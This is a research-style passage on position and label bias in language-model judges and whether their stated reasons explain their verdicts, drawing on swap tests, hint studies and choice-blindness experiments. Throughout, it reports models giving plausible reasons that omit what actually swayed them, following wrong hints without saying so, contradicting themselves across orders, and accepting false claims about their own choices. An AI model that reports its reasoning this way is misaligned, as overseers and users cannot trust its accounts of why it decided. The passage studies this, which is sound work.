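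In some tasks the order determines the correct reason. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied explanations of why a rule system refused a request. One experiment used an artificial gateway that controls which tools a software agent may use. The gateway has a list of eight blocking rules, and the first one that matches a request decides the outcome. Arunkumar gave models 100 refused requests that each matched at least two rules and asked them to explain the refusals.

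When Claude Haiku 4.5 cited exactly one valid rule, that rule was the first matching one in the list 96% of the time, compared with 39% expected by chance. When Arunkumar reversed the list, the rule the model cited most often changed in 92% of cases. This strong dependence on order was correct because the first matching rule was the one that blocked the request, though it would be alarming in a comparison of applicants. Five open models cited the first matching rule only 36% to 55% of the time, and three were close to chance, so they depended too little on order.

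Arunkumar also changed the instructions to say that every matching rule applied independently and that the order had no meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 then cited two or more reasons in 98% of its explanations, up from 50%. The model apparently used the order when it mattered and largely stopped when it didn't. This is encouraging, but the task differs from choosing between candidates because the gateway, not the model, makes the decision, and reordering the rules changes only which rule blocks the request.

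The slot is irrelevant to merit if, once someone has read both candidates, knowing which came first gives no further information about which is better. Random ordering guarantees this. Other orderings may also meet the condition, but that is harder to establish. For example, if an employer lists applicants by application date, the order may carry information about merit because the keenest applicants may have applied first.

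In the hiring experiments, being first was not a sign of quality, because Rozado drew his pairs of CVs at random and Yin and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. A model trained on many sorted lists might still have learned to treat first place as a good sign, which would be a mistake in these experiments. An instruction to ignore the order, like the one in Zheng and colleagues' template, gives the judge no information about how the experimenter chose it. To find out whether models use the order as evidence, researchers could tell a model in one set of prompts that the order is random and in another that it reflects an earlier score. A model that used the order sensibly would favour the first candidate only in the prompts that mention the score.

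## The merits cited for the winner

When swapping the order of two candidates changes a model's verdict, its stated reasons change too, because they now support a different candidate. The new reasons may contradict the old ones or concern other merits. They may also omit the order, which is the only thing the experimenter changed.

### The two replies about R and S

In the invented example, the model picks R (eight years' experience, no certificate) or S (four years and the certificate), whichever comes first. Written out in full, its two replies might contain these claims:

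| Claim | Reply | Kind of claim | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| R has eight years' experience | For R | Fact about one applicant | Still true |
| R has twice as much experience as S | For R | Comparison of facts | Still true |
| Experience matters more here than a certificate | For R | Weight | The reply for S implies the opposite |
| S holds the certificate | For S | Fact about one applicant | Still true |
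| S has a qualification that R lacks | For S | Comparison of facts | Still true |
| A certificate matters more here than extra years | For S | Weight | The reply for R implies the opposite |

A reader with both CVs can confirm that all four factual claims are true. The two claims about weight are harder to check, because the job description doesn't rank the two merits. But the verdict depends on them, since R is stronger on one merit and S on the other. A short reply may only imply the weight, with a phrase like "depth of experience".

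R has four more years of experience than S. Picking R on these two merits alone means treating the certificate as worth less than four years of experience, and picking S means treating it as worth more, so no single value is consistent with both replies.

A single value can fit both verdicts if the slot has a value too. Suppose the certificate is worth five years to the model and being first is worth two. When R comes first, R has an advantage of 4 + 2 = 6 against 5 for S and wins. When S comes first, S has 5 + 2 = 7 against 4 for R and wins. If k is the value of the certificate and b the value of the first slot, whoever comes first wins as long as

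4 − b < k < 4 + b

With k at 5, the reply for S describes the model's weighting correctly. The reply for R has it backwards, because the model would have picked S without the slot's effect. With k at 3, the reply for R would be correct. A reader can't tell from the replies which case applies.

The order might also change the weights. If the certificate is worth three years of experience when R comes first and five when S does, each reply correctly reports the weighting behind its verdict but doesn't mention that the order changed it. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could compare two applicants who both hold the certificate, one with nine years' experience and one with eight. If the order affects only the weights, the applicant with nine years should win in both orders, since any positive weight on experience favours that person. If being first is worth two years of experience,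 the applicant with eight years wins when listed first.

### Three patterns of change

The simplest change is that the model cites different merits. It mentions only experience when it picks R and only the certificate when it picks S. No sentence in one reply conflicts with a sentence in the other, and someone who read both might take them for descriptions of two good applicants.

The model can also cite the same merits but weight them differently. When R wins, it might describe S's certificate as a useful extra. When S wins, it might write that R has worked longer but that S's four years are enough. Anyone who reads both replies can see the disagreement, but an employer normally sees only one.

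In the third pattern, the two replies contain contradictory comparisons. The model might write that R's experience is more relevant to the job and then, after the swap, that S's is. They can't both be true, so either one is false or the model has no settled view of which experience is more relevant.

A contradictory comparison is stronger evidence of a problem than a change in the cited merits. Cited merits are strengths of the winner, so a new winner almost guarantees new merits. A model defending S, for example, will naturally mention the certificate. We therefore learn little from different merits once we know the verdict changed. We learn more from a contradictory comparison, because the model has described the same applicants in incompatible ways.

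Any of these patterns can also arise by chance. A model that samples its output may cite different merits in two runs with the same order, so comparing reasons, like comparing verdicts, requires a same-order baseline.

### What direct evidence exists

No study published by early October 2026 appears to have extracted the merits that models cite for the winner in both orders and counted how often those merits change. Nor does any appear to have counted how often models mention the slot in comparisons where it is known to affect the verdict, so it has not been established that they never mention it.

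Rozado's hiring experiment produced long answers that could be used to study the merits models cite for the winner, but he used them only to extract the winner's name. In his 2025 post, he describes the answers as articulate but lacking "grounding in principled reasoning", and he presents no analysis of their content.

If Rozado's output files contain the full answers, someone could count how often they mention the slot without rerunning the models. They probably couldn't study how the cited merits change with the order, because the CVs probably never changed places, but they could check whether a model praises the same CV differently under a man's name and a woman's.

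*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It pairs descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers with copies that contain one added methodological flaw, such as an unfair comparison or leaked data. The median description has about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes only 2% of the text. Models saw 1,858 such pairs in both orders and had to choose the sounder design.

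Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of the presentations but got only 43% of the pairs right in both orders. That gap of about 23 points is half the share of pairs it got right in exactly one order, so that share, its flip rate, is about 46%. The same calculation gives around 17% for the strongest models tested, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. When a model was right in only one order, the original design was often first, so the flips mostly favoured the first slot.

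Ebadian and colleagues tested whether these half-successes were lucky guesses by a model that favored the first slot. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 a description of the planted flaw, along with the reasons given in the order that led to the correct choice, and asked whether those reasons identified the flaw. The reasons did so in 92% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 76% for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

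By these figures, in about 42% of all pairs (0.46 × 0.92), Claude Opus 4.6 named the flaw and rejected the flawed design in one order but chose that design in the other. When it rejected the design, its reasons were true and relevant. But the flaw it cited can't fully account for its verdict, because the design had the same flaw in both orders.

That share is probably higher than it would be for ordinary pairs, because the researchers removed pairs that a group of models had already solved in both orders, which leaves more pairs that flip. They mostly ran each order once, so some flips may be noise, although noise alone wouldn't favour the first slot. A language model graded the reasons. Human reviewers' judgements imply that about 14% of the pairs may not contain a clear flaw.

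Ebadian and colleagues also give an example of contradictory reasons. One flawed design left certain failures out of a win rate. When the original design came first, the model called this exclusion a "red flag". When the original came second, the model wrote that the exclusion solved a problem "perfectly" by isolating what the experiment was meant to study.

The researchers list self-contradiction among seven failures they saw when models chose a flawed design. Their definition includes contradictions between different settings as well as between different orders. They picked the published examples as illustrations and don't report how often each failure occurred, so the example shows only that models sometimes give contradictory reasons.

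In another of their examples, the model identified that the flawed design leaked information into the experiment, but preferred it anyway because it disclosed the leak. Elsewhere a model treated a design's resemblance to common practice as a sign that it was sound. As with the merits cited for R and S, these facts are true, but it is doubtful how much they should count.

The order of the candidates can affect a model's reasoning even when the verdict stays the same. Ebadian and colleagues compared each model's reported confidence and length of reasoning on pairs it got right in both orders. Several models were less confident and reasoned for longer when the original design came second. The pattern was strongest in the Claude Opus models and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On pairs where a model's confidence was the same in both orders, most of the models with this pattern still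 reasoned for longer when the original came second, so the researchers conclude that extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the drop in confidence.

### Labels that judges leave out

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, also tested whether models mention an irrelevant influence, in this case labels attached to the texts they compare. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare 100 pairs of explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, they added a one-sentence label for each text, such as a claim that it was written in 1950 or in 2025. They then swapped the labels without moving the texts.

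GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when its label dated it to 2025 and 42% when the label dated it to 1950, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts depended on an invented date. Both models also preferred texts labelled as written by a human to texts labelled as written by a language model. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 62% of the time when its label named an expert and the other's label named an unknown source, compared with 44% when the labels were reversed.

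None of the reasons mentioned a label. The models instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. The published tables cover 34 label arrangements with 100 verdicts each, or 3,400 reasons in total. The researchers don't describe how they searched for mentions of labels, so they could have missed an indirect one.

A larger study found exceptions. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges with labels for date, source, and the supposed author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives results for the dates. The shift is the rise, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first text when that text had the newer date:

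| Judge | Explanations, shift | Explanations, reasons mentioning the date | Stories, shift | Stories, reasons mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Llama never mentioned the date, and neither did Claude 3 Haiku, although swapping the date labels moved Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date when comparing explanations but almost never when comparing stories, even though the dates still affected their choices. The study's title therefore overstates its results. Judges that mentioned the date were no less sensitive to it, since Gemma and Qwen shifted about as much as Llama.

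This may be because judges mention a label when it could plausibly count as a merit. A recent explanation of a scientific topic may well be more accurate, but a story isn't better for being new. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) fits this idea, since it describes judges that openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, but didn't express a bias about revised answers. The idea can't explain everything, though, because expert authorship also sounds like a merit in an explanation, and GPT-4o responded to that label without mentioning it.

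The labelled comparisons may also contain an order effect. In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o chose the first story 70% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 71%, averaged over the swapped labels. Both chose the first explanation close to 50% of the time. The labels can't explain the preference for the first story, because each label appeared equally often in each position. But the stories never changed places, so the first ones may have been better. Swapping the stories would have settled this, and the researchers could then have searched the models' reasons for mentions of position.

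### Hints and the position of the right answer

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 multiple-choice medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before each question, the prompt contained three solved examples in which the correct answer was always option B. The researchers wanted to know whether the examples would make the models choose B more often and whether the models' explanations would mention this influence.

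Neither a program that searched for relevant phrases nor the researchers' own inspection found any explanation that mentioned the position of the answer. But the pattern had little influence on the models' choices. When the right answer was somewhere other than B, they chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, and their accuracy was slightly higher than without the pattern. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models mention position when it does affect their answers.

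In a second experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a direct hint, such as "The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, Claude followed it on 80% of questions, ChatGPT on 74% and Gemini on 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of its explanations, so on at least 29% of questions it followed a wrong hint and the program detected no mention of it. The researchers warn that the program may miss subtle acknowledgements.

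These experiments follow earlier work on explanations in general, which Marioriyad and colleagues summarise. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models pushed towards a particular answer wrote step-by-step reasoning that justified the answer without revealing the push. Arcuschin and colleagues reported in 2025 that models sometimes justify an answer with reasoning they hadn't used to reach it. The same year, Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models the correct answer as a hint and found that the models often followed the hint but rarely acknowledged it.

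The evidence from labels and hints suggests that models probably usually leave the slot out of their reasons too. The slot also seems even less natural to mention. A label or a hint is a sentence in the prompt that a model can repeat or treat as evidence, whereas the order of two CVs is only a feature of the layout, and few people would accept it as a reason to hire someone. But in some of these experiments, models mentioned a cue in about half of their explanations, so the rate for one cue doesn't reliably predict the rate for another.

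Some prompts may encourage a model to mention the order. For example, Zheng and colleagues' template tells the judge to disregard it, and the judge might then write that the order did not affect its decision.

### Reasons before or after the verdict

In the two studies by Marioriyad and colleagues, the judge returned the number of the better text and then a short reason. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, point out that reasons written after a verdict are conditioned on it. If a judge has a 55% chance of choosing R and a 45% chance of choosing S, and the software draws R, the judge will then give reasons for preferring R. Those reasons may not show that S was almost as likely to be chosen.

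Asking the judge for reasons before its verdict doesn't solve this. Wang and colleagues measured the spread of the judge's probabilities over verdict options running from 0 to 1. For GPT-4o on the RewardBench benchmark, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it, so GPT-4o was almost certain of the verdict by the time it had written its reasons. The researchers also found that reasoning first made severe position bias more common.

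When a model writes its reasons before its verdict, the slot may affect which merits it writes about, and those merits may then lead it to the verdict. The slot could also affect the verdict directly, whatever the reasons contain. Wang and colleagues' measurements can't distinguish these possibilities, but an experimenter could do so by taking the reasons a model wrote with R first, pasting them into the prompt with S first, and asking only for the verdict. If R still wins, the slot affected the verdict through the reasons. If S wins, the slot affected the verdict directly.

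### A protocol for comparing the reasons

A study to settle these questions would start with an ordinary swap test. For example, a researcher could show a model 300 pairs of applicants in both orders, five times per order, for a total of 3,000 replies. Some pairs should be closely matched and others unequal, and half of the prompts should ask for the verdict before the reasons. Rozado's 700 published CVs would be suitable if weaker applicants were added.

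A coder, either a person or a language model whose work people have checked, would then read one reply at a time and record the criteria cited for the winner, any claim that one criterion matters more than another, and any direct comparison of the two candidates. The researcher should hide the candidates' names and words such as "first" so that the coder can't tell which order produced the reply. Two people should code some of the replies independently to show how far they agree.

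A simple measure of overlap is the number of criteria that two replies share, divided by the number that appear in either:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose that with R first, a model cites experience and leadership in one run, and experience and references in another. The runs share one of the three merits cited, so their overlap is 1/3. With S first, the model cites the certificate and references. This reply's overlap is 0 with the first run and 1/3 with the second, or 1/6 on average. The order accounts for at most the difference between 1/3 and 1/6, since even replies from the same order mostly disagreed. Reporting only the 1/6 would greatly overstate the effect of order.

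The analysis should also compare overlap separately for pairs of runs with the same winner and pairs with different winners. If overlap falls just as much when two runs with the same order pick different winners, the cited merits follow the verdict, whatever changed it. If it falls even when the same candidate wins in both orders, the slot changes the reasons directly. The differences in confidence that Ebadian and colleagues found make the second result plausible.

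Reversals also need to be compared with the disagreement between replies from the same order. Among replies that rank experience and the certificate, let q₁ be the probability that the model ranks experience higher when R comes first, and q₂ the probability when S comes first. The algebra used to separate order from noise in the verdicts applies here too, so the disagreement rate is higher by (q₁ − q₂)² for replies from opposite orders than for replies from the same order. The researcher can count contradictory comparisons in the same way.

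Mentions of the slot have to be sorted by meaning, which a keyword search can't do. "The first candidate has more experience" uses the slot as a name, and "I ignored the order" denies that the order had any influence. Only a statement that the order contributed to the verdict acknowledges the effect. The coder should record these three kinds of mention separately. The coder should also see some invented replies that do acknowledge the order, because a count of zero means little if the method would have missed a real acknowledgment.

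The count should cover only replies about pairs whose verdict depends on the order, since the slot may have had no effect on the others. It should also include a margin of error. If a coder finds no acknowledgements in n independent replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. A hundred such replies would rule out rates above about 3%, and about 300 would rule out rates above 1%. Repeated runs on the same pair are not fully independent, so more replies would be needed.

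The cited merits also need testing. In a similar test, Afolabi and colleagues hid one step of a model's reasoning at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, which suggests that most steps weren't individually necessary, though a model can have several sufficient reasons for one answer. With R and S, the researcher could remove S's certificate, or reduce R's experience a year at a time, and find where the verdict changes in each order. That would show how many years of experience the certificate is worth when R comes first and when S does, and the researcher could compare these values with the weights in the model's replies.

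## Whether reasons that omit the slot explain the choice

In the invented example, a language model picks whichever of R and S comes first, and each time it cites a true merit of the winner without mentioning the order. Whether this omission makes its replies bad explanations depends on what an explanation has to do. Psychologists debated a very similar question about shoppers in the 1970s.

### The argument in premises

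Suppose that the model picks R every time R comes first and S every time S comes first. The case against its stated reasons then goes like this:

1. The slot changed the verdict, because nothing else differed between the two prompts.
2. The slot is a non-merit cause, because the employer listed the applicants in an arbitrary order.
3. The stated reasons omit the slot and mention only merits, such as R's eight years of experience.
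4. Reasons explain why R won rather than S only if they name something that made the difference between R winning and S winning.
5. So the stated reasons don't explain why R won rather than S.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. R's experience and S's certificate were the same in both prompts, and no fixed weighting of them fits both verdicts, so an account that mentions only the candidates' merits must be incomplete.

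An experimenter can check the first two premises without reading the model's replies. Checking the third requires reading them, and the experiments with labels and hints suggest that this premise usually holds.

### Why R, and why R rather than S

Suppose two sprinters run equally fast and one starts two metres ahead. She wins because of the head start. Her training explains why she runs fast, but not why she beats a rival who trained just as hard.

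"Why R?" is like the question about running fast. It asks what makes R a good choice, and eight years' experience would be just as good an answer if S had never applied. "Why R rather than S?" asks what decided between them. R's extra experience is not enough to answer this, because the applicants also differ in the certificate, which favours S. We would still need to know why the experience outweighed the certificate here but not when S came first.

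How much the merits explain depends on how far apart the applicants are. Let β be the advantage of the first slot, as before, and suppose that it is positive and that there is no sampling noise:

| R's lead over S on merit | Winner with R first | Winner with S first | What the merits explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than β | R | R | Both verdicts |
| Between 0 and β | R | S | R's win, which would also happen without a slot advantage |
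| Exactly 0 | R | S | Neither verdict |
| Between −β and 0 | R | S | S's win, which would also happen without a slot advantage |

The second row complicates the argument. If the model rates R slightly higher, R would have won without any order effect, so the merits are enough to account for that verdict. Swapping the applicants gives the slot's advantage to S instead of removing it, so the slot made a difference compared with the opposite order, but not compared with a prompt in which neither slot had an advantage.

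The argument is still sound for the two replies taken together. When the winner changes with the order, at most one of the two verdicts agrees with the model's own ranking on merit, and a reader can't tell from the replies which one, if either, does.

### The cited merits are true

A reply that cites R's eight years' experience is accurate, but it can still be a bad explanation, because R had the same experience when R lost. Claude Opus 4.6 likewise rejected some flawed research designs in only one order, so even a true and highly relevant reason may not determine the verdict.

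Reasons can justify a choice without explaining how it came about. Suppose a judge decides a difficult case by tossing a coin and then writes a sound legal opinion for the winning side. The opinion may justify the ruling well, and other lawyers could learn from it, but it doesn't explain why that side won.

A justification is also useful to an employer, because it confirms that R is qualified if the model's facts are right. But when the model can justify either applicant equally well, its justification doesn't help the employer choose between them, which was the purpose of asking.

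### The slot may act through the merits

Another objection accepts that order affects the choice but holds that it does so indirectly. Seeing R first may make the model give experience more weight, and that extra weight may produce the verdict. If so, a reply that cites the importance of experience correctly reports the immediate cause. The best-known version of this dispute is about people choosing stockings.

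*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality and explained why. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* (Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani) reports that 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of them chose each pair, from left to right. Nisbett and Wilson noticed this position effect by accident while trying to study the effect of smell. It also appeared when 378 people compared four different nightgowns.

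Nobody gave the article's position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have had an effect, almost everyone denied it, often with a worried look.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by judging which causes would plausibly produce such a choice, not by remembering how they made it. The knit and weave of a stocking are plausible reasons to like it, while its place on a table isn't. This theory predicts that people will be particularly bad at reporting order and position effects, which Nisbett and Wilson group under "mechanics of judgment".

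They support the theory with a study by Nisbett and Bellows about a job applicant. Participants read a long file on a woman who wanted to work as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and reported how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people saw only one-line descriptions and guessed what effect such facts would have.

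For ratings of intelligence, the participants' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did no better or worse. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that the accurate reports came from shared knowledge about what signals intelligence, and that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

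The researchers also admit that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Another weakness is that the researchers picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they say their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

The position effect is well known but does not hold in every setting. In *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006) found a preference for the rightmost object in only one spatial arrangement. Nakajima and colleagues found it among people taking chopsticks in a Japanese cafeteria and products in supermarkets, but they cite several studies in which people preferred the middle.

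### Was position the immediate cause?

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, think the interviewers asked the shoppers about the wrong thing. Building on Smith and Miller (1978), they point out that people examine a row of objects one at a time, usually from left to right. If all the stockings are identical, a shopper who prefers each new pair as long as it is no worse than the previous one will end up choosing the last pair.

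On this account, the shopper compared quality at every step, and position only determined the order in which the shopper looked. The shopper is therefore correct to cite quality and to deny that position influenced the choice. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views four flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced her.

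If everyone followed this rule strictly, everyone would choose the rightmost pair, but only 40% did. The rule fits better in a looser version, where shoppers compare each new pair with their favourite so far and, because the stockings are identical, are equally likely to switch or to keep the favourite. Shoppers would then choose the four pairs 12.5%, 12.5%, 25% and 50% of the time from left to right, making the rightmost pair four times as popular as the leftmost. With only 52 shoppers, the difference between these figures and the real ones could easily be due to chance. People who compare only quality can therefore produce a strong position effect, though other rules might fit such a small sample equally well.

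This defence is harder to apply to two candidates. If the model made one such comparison between R and S, each would win half the time in either slot. An order effect needs a rule that treats the slots differently, such as "keep the first applicant unless the second is clearly better". A model following that rule could accurately report that S was not better by enough to displace R. The claim that R is the stronger applicant could still be false. Newell and Shanks themselves note that the shoppers' rule may lead them to wrongly believe that one pair is superior.

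Experiments can test whether position affects choice through judgments of quality. In a mock shop, Nakajima and two other colleagues put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant, so that people picked items from the shelves with the other hand without knowing why this mattered. Those using the right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and those using the left hand took 63% from the leftmost, probably because those items were easier to reach. Taking scissors from a shelf is a different task from judging stockings, but the result is a reason not to assume that position always affects choice through a comparison of merits.

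Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about how to interpret the stocking experiment. Ingram and Prochownik (2014), in *Restrictive and dynamic conceptions of the unconscious*, call the distinction between near and distant causes a weak point in Newell and Shanks's argument and think that unconscious influences remain. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) instead defends the shoppers, arguing that introspection is about the process of deciding, not its causes. On this view, someone can accurately report how they decided without knowing what made them decide that way.

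The objection succeeds only in part for an employer comparing R and S. If the order of the applicants changed how much weight the model gave each qualification, its reply may correctly report the weight it used. But "experience matters more here than a certificate" is a claim about the job, and the job was the same in both prompts. An employer who believed it would mistake an effect of the order for a requirement of the job, and might ask for experience in the next job advertisement. No study has yet established whether order effects in language models work by changing these weights.

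### When the criteria follow the preference

People also change how much weight they give each criterion to suit a preference they already have. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, asked people to judge men and women for stereotypically male or female jobs, such as police chief. Participants changed their view of what the job required to match the credentials of the applicant whose gender fitted the stereotype, but they rated the man's and the woman's strengths similarly. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to criteria before learning the applicants' gender.

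Each participant could have defended the choice by citing a real credential that they sincerely considered important. That credential would still not explain well why the man got the job, because participants would have treated a different credential as important if he had held that one instead. The replies for R and S have the same structure, with the slot in place of gender.

A preference can also change how someone sees the merits. In *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), participants watched one of two interviews with the same college teacher, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, and those who saw the cold version found them irritating. When asked about the connection, participants who saw the cold version got the cause backwards, reporting that his accent and manner had made them dislike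 him.

A language model could do something similar if it described R's experience as more relevant when R came first. Ebadian and colleagues published what look like examples of this, in which the same research design is described in contradictory ways.

### A group effect and a single verdict

Even a large average effect doesn't prove that order decided a particular case. In the stocking study, each of the four identical pairs would have received about 25% of the 52 shoppers' choices if position didn't matter. The two pairs on the right received 6 and 15 percentage points more than that, so position changed at least 21% of the choices, or about 11 of the 52. No one can tell which 11, because a shopper who chose the rightmost pair might have done so without any influence from its position.

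Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, criticize the classic social psychology studies for showing the gap between choices and reasons in groups of people but not in each individual. A stated reason is given for an individual choice, so a group average is indirect evidence against it.

This difficulty is largely absent with language models because an experimenter can repeat the same pair many times in each order. If the model always picks R when R comes first and never when S comes first, the slot changed the verdict for that pair, and showing this doesn't require a group average.

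For other pairs, reasons that omit the slot may explain some choices but not others. Suppose that X wins 90% of the time in the first slot and 70% in the second. Out of every 90 wins in the first slot, 20 to 30 would have been losses in the second, and the other 60 to 70 would have been wins there too. The merits cited for X may explain most of those 60 to 70 well. An experimenter can't tell which wins depended on the slot, but knows that some did. If no reply mentions the slot, the replies as a group leave out one of the causes of the verdicts.

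If an employer has only one verdict, the group flip rate gives a rough estimate of the chance that the order decided it, subject to the conditions discussed earlier. That chance is a reason to distrust the explanation, but it doesn't prove the explanation wrong.

### Omitting the slot without lying

A model normally sees the candidates in only one order, and the prompt doesn't show which candidate it would have picked in the other order. It can therefore omit the slot from its reasons without lying. Those reasons can still fail to explain the choice, because the model may not know what caused it.

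*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment on when it makes sense to say a model lied. The researchers told models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. The models made no secret choice, because every run had the same transcript and left the model in the same state, yet the later answers were spread over the ten options. When the researchers instead wrote a particular choice into the text and marked it as secret, the model gave that option about 99.9% of its answer probability. Once a model had actually made a choice, its explanations followed that choice.

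When a verdict is close, both R and S may be possible continuations just before the model names one, and there may be no hidden decision for the model to describe, accurately or inaccurately, in the reasons it writes afterwards.

People do something comparable. Johansson and colleagues showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the exchange at the time in 46 of 354 trials (13%), and in no more than 26% when later reports are included. The researchers call this failure "choice blindness".

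Participants gave reasons for choosing faces they hadn't chosen with as much emotion, detail and certainty as for those they had. Some cited features that only the substituted face had, which can't have been why they chose the other one. But some described the face they had originally chosen, for example mentioning a smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn. Their reasons still drew on their memory of the real choice, even though they hadn't noticed the switch.

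Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present choice blindness as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. Because the experimenter knows which face each participant picked, they can identify a mistaken reason in a single trial. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, researchers have also found the effect after accounting for attention, engagement with the task and social pressure.

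*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a version of this experiment in which fifty people chose the better of two answers written by language models, then justified their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the page displayed the rejected answer as the one they had selected. People detected the switch 9% of the time, and 39 of the 50 missed all four switches they were shown. One person chose a sensible answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate.

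Wu also tested 15 language-model judges. Each chose between two answers and gave its reasons, then received a calm message congratulating it on having preferred the other answer and asking for more detail. Nine accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33% of cases. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 had called one answer unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred that answer, it described the same text as direct and focused, and criticized the one it had chosen.

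Most of these models did much better than the people, but they had the advantage of seeing their earlier verdict and reasons in the prompt. Wu therefore repeated the test with first replies that contained only the letter of the chosen answer. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. But acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 models, and six still rejected the claim almost every time, so Wu's summary that blindness surges to over 50% applies only to the most affected models.

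Accepting the claim may also be a kind of politeness. In another condition, Wu correctly reminded the models of their choice but pressed them to change it, and the median model did so 91% of the time. The two failures often occurred separately, as many models that rejected a false claim about their choice still changed it under pressure.

Models were more likely to accept a false claim when their original preference was weak, and a change of order also reverses weak preferences most easily. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models tended to stick with an earlier answer when they could see it, but this tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the same answer to another model.

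These experiments show that people and some models can write convincing reasons for a choice they never made, so convincing reasons are weak evidence about what caused a choice. The experiments don't directly test whether a model's reasons leave out the slot. A model can catch a false claim about its verdict by rereading the conversation, but the conversation doesn't show what it would have chosen in the opposite order. A judge could therefore catch Wu's trick every time and still never mention the slot in its reasons.

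### When the candidates are really tied

If R and S are equally good, no merit explains why the model chose R. A better answer than citing R's merits would be that the two were equal, the model had to pick someone, and it took the one listed first. The stockings were also equally good, so a shopper who answered "they're all the same, so I took this one" would have been right.

Giving R's experience as the reason for the verdict implies that the experience decided the choice. An employer who believes this will probably stop looking, while one who learns that the applicants are tied may ask for references, hold another interview or toss a coin. Even when the prompt demands a winner, the model can still add that the choice was close.

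Ties therefore support the argument more than they weaken it, because in a tie the slot alone determines whether R or S wins. It is uncertain how often models really face ties, since sampling has revealed small preferences in many pairs that looked tied at temperature 0.

### Predicting, rationalising and explaining

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) sets a general standard for such claims. It is about language models that account for human decisions, such as choices between gambles, rather than their own verdicts, but much of its reasoning applies to both.

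Wang distinguishes three things a model can do. It can predict what people choose, which requires only accurate forecasts. It can generate a rationale, which is a coherent and plausible account of a choice. It can also explain the decision, which requires evidence that its account tracks what produced the choice. Wang argues that researchers too often credit a model with explaining decisions when it has only forecast them well and given persuasive rationales.

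Before crediting a model's account with explaining a choice, researchers would have to specify what the account is supposed to track, rule out weaker systems that would produce equally good text, choose a test suited to the claim, and limit the conclusion to the kind of task they tested. Suppose a model predicts that someone will refuse a gamble because they dislike losses. A general dislike of risk could lead to the same refusal. To tell the two apart, researchers could describe the same outcomes as gains or as losses, or change the reference point from which people count them. A successful test would only support an explanation of loss-driven choices in that setting.

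Wang discusses four opposing views:

- Some researchers regard accurate prediction as a central scientific achievement, even if nobody understands the mechanism. Wang agrees but objects to calling it explanation.
- Others treat explanation as communication, so that a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps someone understand or contest a decision. Wang accepts this for rationales written for users but thinks that scientific explanation demands more.
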